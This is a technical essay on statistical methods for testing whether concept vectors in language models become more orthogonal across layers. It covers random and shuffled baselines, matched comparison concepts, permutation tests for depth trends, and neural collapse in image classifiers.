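The child-minus-parent vector for lant and blegg is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with the blegg vector is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0. The vector from lant to nant, (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), is also orthogonal to the blegg vector and to the vector from blegg to rube. The theory derives these relations for real hierarchies, but here they hold for invented words, and they would hold for any other way of sorting the six tokens.

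Real whitening subtracts the mean row, which changes the cosine between any two of the six token vectors from 0 to −0.2. The parent–child relation still holds exactly if each concept vector is the average of its tokens' vectors.

Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that the invented hierarchy would still approximately satisfy the theory, because high-dimensional vectors are almost orthogonal anyway, with typical cosines of about 1/√*d*. This argument is less complete than the six-token example. If the whitened rows are equally long, whitening guarantees that their mean squared cosine is about 1/*d*, but a few cosines can still be large. Some are in Gemma, where sibling categories remain clearly aligned after whitening.

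The emotion result is also less damaging than it looks. Golechha and colleagues expected words for joy to have negative values along the sadness axis, but found them spread around zero. In a reply, Kiho Park, the original paper's first author, objected that their plot didn't use a vector for joy. When he estimated vectors for sadness and joy from their word lists, the sadness vector had a cosine of 0.22 with the joy vector and 0.68 with sadness minus joy. The two emotions are therefore slightly aligned in these coordinates rather than orthogonal, as concepts with the same parent should be. This is little help to someone who wants to steer a model from sadness to joy by reversing one vector.

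### Set inclusion and the split-data test

Park and colleagues added several baselines in a revised version of their paper. The first keeps the real category vectors but gives each category a randomly chosen parent. Because the resulting cosines are far from zero, Park and colleagues conclude that high dimension alone doesn't explain the original result.

That conclusion is too strong, because the random parent *p* appears in both vectors being compared. If a category vector *w* is orthogonal to *p* and equally long, the cosine between *w* − *p* and *p* is −0.71. In the six-token example, pairing lant with the wrong parent, rube, gives −0.5, even though the hierarchy is nonsense. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space would therefore also produce values far from zero in this baseline. The baseline shows that the choice of parent matters, but not that the hierarchy has to be meaningful.

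The second baseline shuffles the rows of the matrix among the tokens. Each category then consists of random words, but the words assigned to "mammal" are still a subset of those assigned to "animal". With all words included, the parent–child cosines remained close to zero. Park and colleagues attribute this to set inclusion.

Suppose each concept vector is the average of its words' whitened vectors, which are independent and have length *L*. A parent concept has *N* words, of which *n* belong to the child.

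1. The parent's average has an expected squared length of *L*²/*N*.
2. Only the *n* shared words contribute to the expected dot product between the two averages. Their contribution is *nL*²/(*nN*), which is also *L*²/*N*.
3. The two values are equal, so the parent vector is orthogonal to the child-minus-parent vector, apart from small chance deviations.

This explains the results for both the nonsense and the shuffled categories. It also means that the original result, obtained from all the words, was not evidence that Gemma represents meaning in this way.

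To break the set inclusion, Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from a separate random 70% of the words. The cosines for the real categories stayed close to zero, but those for shuffled rows moved to around −0.2, which Park and colleagues call highly nontrivial in a space of this dimension.

The same arithmetic explains this value. With separate 70% samples, the expected dot product between the averages is still *L*²/*N*, but the parent's squared length rises to *L*²/(0.7*N*) because the parent vector now averages fewer words. The parent vector therefore has a negative dot product with the child-minus-parent vector. The cosine is about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and −0.14 if it has five times as many. The shift comes from noise in the parent's vector. It is negligible for real categories because their words have something in common, which makes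 the signal large compared with the noise.

The test therefore shows that WordNet categories have reproducible vectors in Gemma. Park and colleagues also show this directly. Words left out of the estimation project onto their category's vector about as strongly as the theory requires, while random words don't.

It is less clear that the test establishes orthogonality as a separate fact. If a parent's words divide completely among its children, the parent's average is a weighted average of the children's averages. The dot products between the parent and its child-minus-parent vectors then have a weighted average of zero, for any words and in any coordinates. In that case, a curve centred on zero is not evidence of orthogonality, and only the scatter of individual children around zero could be. LDA vectors need not satisfy this identity, as the failure without whitening shows, so it may explain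 only part of the result.

| Control | What it keeps | Result | What it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense categories | Real word vectors and set inclusion | Similar plots | The plots don't require meaningful categories |
| Random matrix | Real categories and set inclusion | Similar plots | The plots don't require training |
| Random parent | Real category vectors | Cosines far from 0 | Little, because the parent appears in both vectors |
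| Shuffled rows, all words | Set inclusion | Cosines near 0 | Set inclusion is enough to produce orthogonality |
| Shuffled rows, separate 70% samples | Category sizes and partial overlap | Cosines around −0.2 | Real categories have reproducible vectors |

Golechha and colleagues were right about the plots and the original evidence, but the split-data test shows that Gemma's categories differ from random ones. Neither side tested a trend with depth, since both examined only one matrix at the end of the network. Park and colleagues say their whitening method works only for the final layer, and they leave the geometry of internal layers open. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) study hierarchies in intermediate layers, including multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", which the unembedding method can't handle.

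If one concept's examples are a subset of another's, the overlap alone can determine the angles between their vectors at any layer. Arbitrary concepts should therefore have the same pattern of overlap as the concepts they replace.

### An explanation from word co-occurrence

Beating a shuffled baseline doesn't reveal why the real concepts are arranged as they are. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, obtain the parent–child pattern without a language model. Their starting point is that words close together in WordNet, such as "tree" and "plant", appear near each other in text more often than words further apart. They measure this with

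M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j)),

where *P*_ij is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur within the same short stretch of text and *P*_i is the frequency of word *i*. The value is zero if the words occur together only as often as chance would have it. On average it falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet.

Earlier work showed that word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from co-occurrence, in effect computes the leading eigenvectors of this matrix. Nava and Wyart prove that when *M* depends only on distance in a regular tree, the leading eigenvectors separate the broadest branches first, such as animals from plants, and later ones separate finer branches, such as birds from fish. The exceptions are eigenvectors that vary only with a word's level in the tree. In both word2vec and Gemma's unembedding matrix, with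 or without whitening, the leading eigenvectors match this prediction much better than they do after vectors are randomly reassigned to words.

They then applied the split-data test of Park and colleagues to artificial word vectors built only from the fitted exponential curve. The child-minus-parent vectors were again nearly orthogonal to the parent vectors, though not exactly orthogonal even without noise. Replacing the parents with random ones moved the cosines well away from zero, as in Gemma.

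The co-occurrence model passes the split-data test because words of one category have similar neighbours in text and therefore similar vectors, so an average over 70% of them predicts the rest. The model doesn't keep a refinement separate from its parent to help later processing. Gemma may still use the arrangement for that purpose, but the test can't establish this. Static word vectors, such as those from word2vec, are therefore a useful extra baseline for text models. They contain the statistics of the language without any layers, so if they give the cosines found late in a network, the late layers need not have created the separation.

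### Six moral foundations at every layer

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, uses matched concepts in a study of all layers of a network. He trained linear probes for the six categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of moral judgment. The categories are care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The main model was OLMo-2 1B, which has 16 layers and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. He trained each probe on 32 pairs of sentences, each pair matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic.

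The mean cosine between the six vectors hardly changes with depth. It starts at 0.216 in the first layer, peaks at 0.274 in layer 6, falls to 0.232 in layer 13 and ends at 0.262. All the individual cosines are positive, so the signed and absolute means are equal. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a second model that routes tokens to different subnetworks, the values are between 0.219 and 0.287. Neither model's results support the claim that concepts grow more orthogonal with depth.

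A value of 0.26 is far above the random floor of 0.018, but any contrast between loaded and neutral text might produce it. Reblitz-Richardson therefore trained six more probes in the same way, for sentiment, register (level of formality), grammaticality, tense, number and topic. At layer 7 their mean cosine was 0.013, against about 0.24 for the moral vectors in the same bootstrap analysis, which repeats the estimate on resampled sentence pairs. All six probes classified well, so probe failure doesn't explain the low value.

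The figure of 0.013 is a signed mean, so large cosines of opposite sign could have cancelled, but another of his measurements rules this out. The leading principal axis of the six comparison vectors accounts for 18.3% of their total squared length, compared with 17.9% for random vectors. The 18.3% share implies that the comparison vectors' root-mean-square cosine is at most about 0.10.

He also built a deliberately flawed version in which six non-moral concepts shared one set of 40 neutral sentences. The mean cosine rose to 0.53, close to the 0.5 that shared negative examples can produce alone. The format of the comparison data thus changed the baseline about fortyfold, and a battery with this flaw would have made the moral concepts look unusually orthogonal instead of unusually similar.

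The moral foundations also form a family, whereas the six comparison concepts, which include tense, number and grammaticality, have little to do with one another. The contrast between 0.24 and 0.013 may therefore reflect relatedness in general. Reblitz-Richardson notes that moral sentences are also emotionally charged and that he has not tested a set of emotional, non-moral concepts. Six emotions or six kinds of crime-free social conflict would be stricter comparisons. Scherbakov and colleagues found a typical cosine of about 0.3 across a large collection of contrasts in another model, so concepts outside one narrow topic can have much more similar vectors than Reblitz-Richardson's six do.

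Each probe has 2,049 parameters and only 64 training sentences, so the vectors are probably noisy. To check, Reblitz-Richardson retrained each probe on 200 bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement from the same 32 pairs, and compared the results with the original vector. The average cosine was 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and generally above 0.80, his threshold for stability, in later layers. This threshold is lenient because the samples reuse the original pairs. Even a difference of means computed from pure noise would have a cosine of about 0.71 with its bootstrap copies. For difference-of-means vectors, a cosine of 0.80 would correspond to a reliability of only about 0.44. Probes behave somewhat differently, so these numbers are a rough guide. If the early vectors are noisier, their measured cosines fall further below the true ones, so the true cosines could decline with depth even though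 the measured curve is flat.

The recipe matters as well. Differences of means gave a mean cosine of 0.41 in the same study, compared with 0.22 for probe weights.

Reblitz-Richardson also followed the moral vectors through 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps, averaging over layers 6 to 15:

| Training step | Mean cosine | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
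| 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.87 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 0.96–0.98 |

Early training made the vectors less orthogonal, and later training partly reversed this. At step 0 the probes performed at chance, so the low cosine there is noise. An earlier run without a fixed random seed for the probes produced jumps between 0.28 and 0.38 at some checkpoints, and fixing the seed removed them. A depth profile could contain similar jumps if the seed changes from layer to layer.

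Moral foundations theory groups care, fairness and liberty as "individualizing" foundations and the other three as "binding" ones. To test whether the vectors form these groups, Reblitz-Richardson compared cosines within and between groups, then repeated the calculation for every way of dividing the six concepts into two groups of three. There are only 10 such divisions, because swapping the two groups gives the same division. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.10, so the test could not have reached 0.05. The observed p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80. With eight concepts, there would be 35 divisions into equal groups, and the smallest possible p-value would be 0.029.

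The effect measured with the study's moral dilemma probes is much smaller when the baseline is real concepts instead of random vectors. Each dilemma sets two foundations against each other, such as care and authority. At the layer where the share was largest, an average of 11.8% of a dilemma vector's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the vectors for its two foundations. That is more than a hundred times the roughly 0.1% expected for a random vector, but only 2.7 times the 4.4% found in planes spanned by foundations that the dilemma doesn't involve. Averaging over layers instead of selecting the best one lowers the second ratio to 2.3.

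### Building a matched battery

A good comparison set has the same number of concepts as the original and differs from it only in the property under study. Four features need particular care.

How often a word appears in training may affect how well the network represents it. For each word or phrase in the original examples, the researcher can choose a comparison item from the same frequency band in a large text collection. Matching only the average frequency of the two sets isn't enough if one set mixes very common words with very rare ones.

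Each comparison concept needs as many positive and negative examples as the concept it is compared with, drawn from the same number of independent texts. A concept with 1,000 sentences from 10 stories doesn't match one with 1,000 sentences from 1,000 stories. Even with equal samples, one set of vectors can be noisier than the other, so checking at each layer that the two sets are about equally reliable helps.

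The comparison examples should match the original examples in length, sentence structure, source and the position of the recorded token. If a language model wrote the originals, the same model should write the comparison examples from equivalent instructions. The pattern of examples shared between concepts also has to match, including any common neutral texts, subsets and correlated labels.

A family of related concepts needs to be compared with another family whose members are related to a similar degree. For nouns, the researcher can choose sets with the same distances in WordNet, such as four birds and two fish to match four fruits and two vegetables. For abstract concepts, the researcher can use human ratings of relatedness or co-occurrence counts instead. Co-occurrence counts are better for ruling out the explanation that Nava and Wyart propose.

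The measure of relatedness should come from outside the network, because choosing comparison concepts by their cosines in an early layer can create a false trend. Suppose that true cosines between candidate pairs vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that estimation noise also has a standard deviation of 0.1. Pairs selected for an observed cosine of 0.2 then have a true cosine of only about 0.1 on average. In a later layer with independent noise, their mean observed cosine falls to about 0.1 even if the true cosines are unchanged. The comparison concepts therefore seem to separate with depth, and a real decline in the original set looks ordinary by comparison.

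One battery is also rarely enough. Resampling sentence pairs, as Reblitz-Richardson did, measures the uncertainty due to the choice of sentences, but six other non-moral concepts might have given a different baseline. Researchers can draw many batteries from a large pool of suitable concepts and compute a depth profile for each. As with random seeds, a threshold of 0.05 requires at least 19 independently chosen batteries. Batteries that share many concepts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

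A comparison with perfectly matched concepts can give a null result even when training has separated concepts. If the network separates moral concepts, emotions and types of furniture to the same degree, their curves coincide. This shows that training didn't separate the moral concepts more than the others. Detecting the separation common to all of them requires a comparison with an untrained network or random vectors.

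## Testing the trend across layers

The baselines described so far give an expected value, or a spread of values, at each layer. The claim that orthogonality grows with depth is about the change between layers, and comparing two curves by eye doesn't test it. A test needs a null distribution for the trend itself, so researchers have to simulate whole depth profiles and measure the trend in each.

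### A null distribution for the slope

The simplest measure of a trend is the slope of a straight line through the profile. If *m*_ℓ is the mean absolute cosine at layer ℓ and *x*_ℓ is the depth of that layer, the slope is

b = Σ(x_ℓ − x̄) m_ℓ / Σ(x_ℓ − x̄)²,

where *x̄* is the average depth. A negative slope means that the vectors become more orthogonal. To compare networks, researchers should express depth as a fraction of the whole. Layer 24 is 86% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B but only 71% of the way through Ministral-3-8B, two of the models in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

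The test has six steps:

1. Before looking at any cosines, fix the concepts, the estimation method, the statistic, the range of layers and the direction of the expected trend.
2. Compute the real profile and its slope.
3. Draw one label shuffle, or one set of random numbers for the covariance-matched null, and use it at every layer to produce a complete null profile.
4. Compute the slope of that profile.
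5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 *B* times.
6. Count the null slopes that are at least as negative as the real one. If there are *k*, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*).

Fixing the analysis plan in advance is important because a researcher can otherwise find a decline by dropping an awkward early layer, switching to squared cosines or starting the fit at the highest point. It also makes failed predictions visible. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry (2026) set down seven predictions about how concepts form across depth before his analysis, and he reports that one of them, about the best layers for intervention, was not supported.

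With 999 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The estimated p-value also varies between sets of draws. If the true value is 0.05, estimates from 999 draws have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so a result near the threshold needs more draws.

When there are few distinct ways to relabel the data, more random draws can't lower the smallest possible p-value, as in the grouping test for the six moral foundations. The risk-taking study compared directions that change a model's behaviour with directions that change its self-reports. Only 21 label assignments exist for this comparison, so the p-value can't fall below 0.048, and all four models gave this minimum. The paper relies on the size of the difference instead.

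### Four layers on three scales

A significant slope can still be misleading if the real cosines are larger than the random ones throughout. In the following invented example, six concepts have about twice the mean absolute cosine of covariance-matched random vectors at every layer. The standardised score is the difference between the real and random means divided by the standard deviation of the null, which I calculate for 15 independent pairs.

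| Layer | Participation ratio | Observed | Null | Difference | Ratio | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.178 | 0.182 | 2.02 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.23 | 0.113 | 0.117 | 2.04 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.080 | 0.080 | 2.00 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.11 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 1.96 | 4.9 |

The observed curve and the null both fall by 69%, so their ratio hardly changes, although the distance between them falls by 70%. Relative to random vectors with the same spread, the concepts are about as similar in the last layer as in the first.

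The slope test on the raw cosines still gives a significant result. The observed slope is −0.082 per layer, while the null slopes average −0.040, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The real slope is steeper because the real curve is twice as high, so the same proportional decline produces twice the slope. Subtracting the average null profile doesn't correct for this, because it shifts the real slope and every null slope by the same amount and leaves the p-value unchanged.

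When the line is fitted to logarithms, its slope measures proportional change per layer. The curves for concepts and random vectors both fall by about 32% per layer, and their logarithmic slopes differ by only 0.01, well within the variation between null profiles. On this scale, there is no evidence that the concepts separate faster than random vectors do.

Each scale depends on an assumption about how real similarity combines with chance alignment:

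- The difference assumes that the two add up, so that an excess of 0.05 means the same thing whether the null is 0.06 or 0.18.
- The ratio assumes that real similarity grows and shrinks in proportion to chance alignment.
- The standardised score measures the excess in units of the null's spread. It therefore rises when the null becomes narrower, for example because the researcher adds concepts, even if the cosines stay the same.

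In the table, the ratio and the standardised score agree because the null's standard deviation is proportional to its mean. They can disagree when a few dominant axes make the null distribution unusually wide at some layers.

Dividing by the null can make a constant similarity appear to rise with depth, as it can when layers increase in width. Suppose two concepts have a real cosine of 0.3 at every layer, and chance alignment adds a random amount with the variance given by the participation ratio. Between the first and last layers of the example, the ratio of the mean absolute cosine to its null rises from 1.8 to 5.3, and the difference between them rises from 0.14 to 0.24. Subtracting the null works for mean squared cosines because the real and random parts add. The expected values are 0.14 in the first layer and 0.095 in the last, the nulls are 0.05 and 0.005, and the excess is 0.09 in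 both.

The right scale depends on the claim. A logarithmic slope suits the claim that concepts separate more than other vectors with the same spread, and the excess squared cosine suits a claim about a fixed amount of real similarity. The raw cosine, whatever its cause, matters for how much steering towards one concept also steers towards another. Trying three scales and reporting the most favourable one can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to almost 15%.

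*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses yet another scale to compare the representations of different networks. With τ as the upper limit of the null distribution, its corrected score is

max((s − τ)/(s_max − τ), 0),

where *s* is the measured similarity and *s*_max its largest possible value. The correction changed a published trend. The correlation between a global measure of similarity to vision models and the capability of the language models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while a measure based on nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. For cosines between concept vectors this scale has two drawbacks. It behaves much like the difference when τ is small, and it sets every value below τ to zero, so it can't show whether concepts are more orthogonal than the null.

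### Averaging cosines instead of vectors

Researchers sometimes want a single cosine for a range of layers, for instance to compare the early third of a network with the late third. They could average each concept's vectors over the layers and then compute the cosine between the averages, or compute the cosine within each layer and then average the cosines. The two methods can give very different results because concept directions rotate with depth.

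In all four models in the risk-taking study, a typical steering direction is almost unrelated to the version of it eight layers away. The exception is a direction based on the model's responses while it plays a risk-seeking persona. Versions of that direction still have a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with each other when they are 14 to 16 layers apart.

Estimation noise is unlikely to account for most of this rotation. *Geometric Evolution Maps* measured the cosine between a concept's vectors at the start and end of the range of layers where it becomes separable. Across 17 concepts in 29 models, 91.5% of the values were below 0.5. In seven of the models, two estimates made at the same layer from separate halves of the data had an average cosine of 0.970. The paper measured this agreement where the concepts are most separable. Estimates from the first layers of the range are probably noisier, so the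 true rotation may be somewhat smaller.

A two-layer example shows what can go wrong when vectors are averaged first:

| Layer | Concept A | Concept B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 |
| Average of the vectors | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0.3, 0.4, −0.3, 0.4) | 0 |

The mean absolute cosine within layers is 0.6, but the averaged vectors are perpendicular. Averaging the vectors also brings in comparisons between concept A at one layer and concept B at another, which are mostly noise when directions rotate as much as they do here.

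The risk-taking study found that the two methods differed roughly eightfold on its data, and it attributes this to averaging nearly orthogonal vectors. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the cosine at layer 2 of the example were 0.6 instead of −0.6, the averaged vectors would also have a cosine of 0.6, even though each concept's two versions are perpendicular. Changes of sign and chance similarities between layers probably contribute too.

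### Dependence between layers

The p-value from an ordinary regression across a network's 24 layers is calculated as if deviations from the line at different layers were independent. In a residual stream, each layer adds an update to what earlier layers have written, so a chance similarity between two concept vectors at layer 10 usually persists at layer 11. A rotation that all the concept vectors share doesn't remove this dependence, because it leaves every cosine between them unchanged.

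The effect on the p-value can be large. Suppose the true profile is flat and the deviations at neighbouring layers have a correlation of 0.9, which falls to 0.81 two layers apart, 0.73 three layers apart, and so on. With 24 layers, two errors combine:

- Long runs of high or low values resemble trends, so the slope varies 2.2 times as much as it would with independent layers.
- The points stay close to whatever line the run happens to follow, so the regression estimates the size of the deviations at only 57% of its true value.

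Together, these make the standard error too small by a factor of almost 4. A test for trend at the 5% level would then give a false positive for more than half of all flat profiles.

Using the same shuffle at every layer avoids this problem because the null profiles then contain the same kind of persistent deviations as the real profile. Drawing a new shuffle at each layer would remove the dependence between layers, and in this example the null slopes would vary less than half as much as they should.

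*One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related error in locating the layer where a signal first appears. A common rule places the onset at the first of three consecutive layers at which a probe beats its shuffled-label threshold. The researchers tested this rule on artificial data with 65 stages and a weak signal that began at stage 20. The rule placed the onset at stage 22 when the stages were independent, but at stage 1 when neighbouring stages had a correlation of 0.9. Requiring five consecutive stages recovered stage 20, and the researchers adopted that rule before examining any real activations.

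They then applied both rules to shuffled-label profiles from the 48 blocks of Boltz-1, a network that predicts protein structures. The three-layer rule found a false onset in 12% to 17% of the profiles, and the five-layer rule in 4% to 7%. If the layers were independent, the three-layer rule would do so in fewer than 1%. A statement such as "the concepts separate from layer 12 onwards" needs the same check, which involves applying the rule to each null profile, with thresholds computed from the other null profiles, and counting how often it finds an onset.

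Five layers may not be enough in another network. Even in the artificial data, the five-layer rule gave an uncertainty interval for the weak signal that ran from stage 0 to stage 22, so the estimate, though correct, was much less certain than it looked.

### Dependence between pairs

There is also less evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Six concepts form 15 pairs, but each concept belongs to five of them. If one concept's vector has a large component that the others share, such as general positivity, that component raises all five cosines at once.

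The size of the effect follows from a simple model in which the cosine of concepts *i* and *j* is

c_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij.

Here *a*_i is the tendency of concept *i* to have high cosines with all the other concepts, and *e*_ij is specific to the pair. The variance of the average over all pairs of *K* concepts is 4Var(*a*)/*K* plus Var(*e*) divided by the number of pairs. If the concept terms account for half the variance of a single cosine, the correct standard error is larger than the one that assumes independent pairs by a factor of 1.7 with six concepts and 3.2 with 20. The factor grows as concepts are added because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of concepts.

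The permutation test takes care of the dependence that arises under the null, because every draw recomputes all the pairs. Its p-value applies only to the chosen concepts, however. To estimate how the slope might differ for other concepts of the same kind, researchers can resample the concepts:

1. Draw *K* concepts from the original *K* with replacement, and use the same selection at every layer.
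2. Average the cosines over all pairs, leaving out any pair formed by two copies of the same concept.
3. Compute the slope on the chosen scale.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the central 95% of the slopes as the interval.

Leaving out pairs of copies is essential because a vector has a cosine of 1 with itself. With six concepts, an average of one pair in six consists of copies, and keeping these pairs would raise a mean absolute cosine of 0.11 to about 0.26.

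Six concepts are too few for a precise interval, since a typical resample contains only four different ones. It helps to also remove each concept in turn and recompute the slope. If the decline disappears when one concept is removed, it isn't a general property of the set.

Related concepts may need to be resampled together. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues resampled whole families of proteins, since proteins in one family have similar sequences and shapes, and their intervals became about twice as wide. A study of emotions, moral values and professions could resample those three groups in the same way, but it would need many more groups to get a useful interval.

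Measurements from the same model aren't independent either. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compared removing a concept at the layer where it is most separable with removing it at a layer just after the region around that peak. The later layer worked better in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. If all the combinations were independent, the p-value would be around 10⁻¹⁷. The paper instead computed one success rate for each of the 29 models and obtained *p* = 0.0013.

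The risk-taking study fitted a regression to 1,296 absolute cosines, from 36 pairs of steering methods at several layers of four models. The kinds of method in a pair explained 60% of the variation, and depth explained a further 4.5%. These percentages are useful for describing the data. The study also reports *p* < 0.001 for a curved effect of depth, from a model that gives each pair its own average level. This p-value is probably too small, because the model doesn't account for the correlation between neighbouring layers or for methods that appear in several pairs.

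In the same data, an average over all pairs would hide two patterns. Directions from methods in the same group, such as two kinds of task instruction, became less orthogonal with depth, with their absolute cosine rising at a rate of up to 0.74 over the full depth of a network. The absolute cosine between directions that change behaviour and directions that change self-reports stayed almost flat. If a researcher expects such groups, the plan should specify a separate profile for each.

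### Claims about a best layer

Some studies claim that concepts are most orthogonal at a particular layer. Testing each layer at the 5% level makes false findings likely. With 32 independent layers, the chance of at least one is 81%. Real layers are correlated, which lowers this chance by an unknown amount. About seven in ten of the shuffled profiles from Boltz-1 exceeded the threshold in at least one of the 48 blocks, compared with the nine in ten expected if the blocks were independent.

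A Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of layers. With 32 layers it becomes 0.0016, which requires at least 639 draws, and the correction is stricter than necessary when layers are correlated. The maximum statistic, a method from Westfall and Young, adapts to the correlation:

1. At each layer, subtract the null mean from the observed value and divide by the null's standard deviation.
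2. Record the lowest of these scores over all the layers.
3. Do the same for each null profile, choosing its own lowest score.
4. Compare the observed lowest score with the lowest scores of the null profiles.

The first step uses scores because the level and spread of the null distribution for mean absolute cosine change with depth. Without them, the lowest value would usually come from the layer with the lowest baseline.

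*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses the corresponding method for the best match between layers of two networks. In its simulations of unrelated networks, the best match scored higher with 128 layers than with 2. Correcting each pair of layers separately didn't remove this inflation, because the search for the best pair came after the correction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same method, repeating the search after every shuffle.

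A statistic that involves a search over layers needs a null that includes the same search. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared the direction from false to true statements in a model told to answer honestly with the corresponding direction in a model told to lie. It measured rotation as the largest drop in the cosine between these two directions from any layer in the first half of the network to any layer in the second half. With 32 layers, there are 256 such pairs of layers. If both directions were noise with a participation ratio of 20, and the layers were independent, the largest drop would average about 0.8. Correlation between layers would reduce this. The paper found a much larger change, from nearly parallel to nearly opposite directions, but a drop of 0.5 would be hard to interpret without a matching null.

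A layer counts as special only if it also does better than other layers at a similar depth. *Geometric Evolution Maps* compared its preferred layers with depth-matched alternatives, and the preferred layers did better in only 263 of 493 cases, which is compatible with chance. The advantage they had shown before this comparison came from intervening later in the network.

### Final layers and curves that change direction

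The ends of a network can dominate a trend. The last layers prepare the output, and some libraries apply an extra normalization step before returning the final activations, which can change the angles. Suppose the cosine is 0.20 in the first 23 layers and 0.10 in the last. A line fitted to all 24 layers falls by 0.023 from first to last, even though only the last layer differs. If we compared just the first and last layers, we would find that the cosine halves. The plan should state whether the range includes the token embeddings and the final layer, and the results should include a fit without them.

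The definition of a measure can also create an effect at the final layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* measures how well a concept's direction at the end of a region agrees with its direction at the next layer. The last layer has no next layer, so for the 493 of 1,091 regions that end there, the calculation compares the direction with itself and gives exactly 1. Including these regions raises the average from 0.828 to 0.906 and exaggerates the rise with depth, as the paper points out.

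A straight line also poorly summarizes a curve that changes direction. Yang and colleagues' two truth directions go from parallel to orthogonal to nearly opposite, so their absolute cosine falls and then rises, and a fitted slope could be close to zero. Such curves may be common. In a study of seven concepts and 35 models, Henry found that the separation between examples with and without a concept often peaks several times across depth.

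The opposite mistake is to treat a significant slope as evidence of a steady decline. The values 0.40, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.10 have a slope of −0.07 per layer, close to the −0.082 of the earlier example, but the cosine more than doubles between the second and third layers. Lei and Cooper's curve also falls, rises and falls again. Reporting the largest rise from any layer to a later one (0.20 for the four values above) alongside the slope would reveal such reversals.

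If theory or earlier data predict a turning point, researchers can split the layers there in advance and test the slope in each range, correcting for the number of ranges. If they locate the turning point from the observed curve, they have to locate it again in every null profile.

For a curve that falls quickly and then levels off, the depth at which most of the change has occurred is more informative than a slope. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues used the first layer at which a probe reached 90% of its total improvement over the first block, and found values between layers 14 and 27 of 48. The same measure works for a falling cosine curve, with the lowest value in place of the highest. Noise affects where the lowest value falls, so the measure needs an interval from resampled concepts.

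## What a result beyond the baselines would show

If a depth profile falls more steeply than the profiles from shuffled labels, covariance-matched random vectors and untrained networks, then estimation noise, the layer's overall spread and the architecture, respectively, could not have produced the decline alone. Training probably arranged these concepts in a particular way, but that is a weaker claim than refinement. If a network refines its concepts, its later layers should make it easier to recognize or change one concept without affecting the others, but training can make vectors nearly orthogonal without this benefit.

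### Neural collapse

The best-documented case comes from image classifiers. Engineers often continue training after a classifier labels every training image correctly, because the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed three types of network through this phase on seven datasets. In the last hidden layer, the activations of each class gathered ever more tightly around their mean. After subtraction of the overall mean, the class means approached equal length, and the cosine between any two of them approached

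−1/(K − 1),

where *K* is the number of classes. With three classes, the means point in directions 120° apart. Vectors that sum to zero and have equal lengths always have this average cosine, so what training adds is the equal lengths and the same cosine for every pair.

Class vectors in a fully collapsed layer can be closer to orthogonal than the random vectors of a strict baseline. With ten classes, the layer's activations vary equally in nine dimensions, so matched random vectors have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.27, compared with 0.11 for the class vectors. That 0.11 is still far above the isotropic baseline, which is only 0.012 at a width of 4,096. With 1,000 classes at a width of 2,048, the class vectors' mean absolute cosine is 0.001, well below the isotropic 0.018.

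Collapse also produces a trend with depth. In *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023) measured the average gap between each cosine and −1/(K − 1) in three networks, one of them with six layers of constant width. In most cases the gap kept shrinking up to the last layers. The spread within classes shrank mainly in the shallower layers and then levelled off, except on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The measurements all used training images, so they don't show how far the pattern extends to new images.

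Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained networks of the same six-layer design from ten seeds each. In the last hidden layer, the distance between the arrangement of the class means and the ideal one fell from 1.01 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.27 to 0.19 on CIFAR-100. If the measure scales both arrangements to the same overall size, as its starting values suggest, random isotropic class means at this width would have distances of about 0.05 for ten classes and 0.15 for 100. The trained means would then be no closer to the ideal than random directions are. Training mainly corrected the very uneven arrangement in the untrained network.

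The same study points to silent units as a possible mechanism. By the end of training, 24% to 56% of the units in the last hidden layer were silent for a typical class, and many of these units responded to other classes. If each unit responded to only one class, the class means would be exactly orthogonal before centring. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto caution that their evidence is correlational and that the silent units may be specific to the ReLU activation function.

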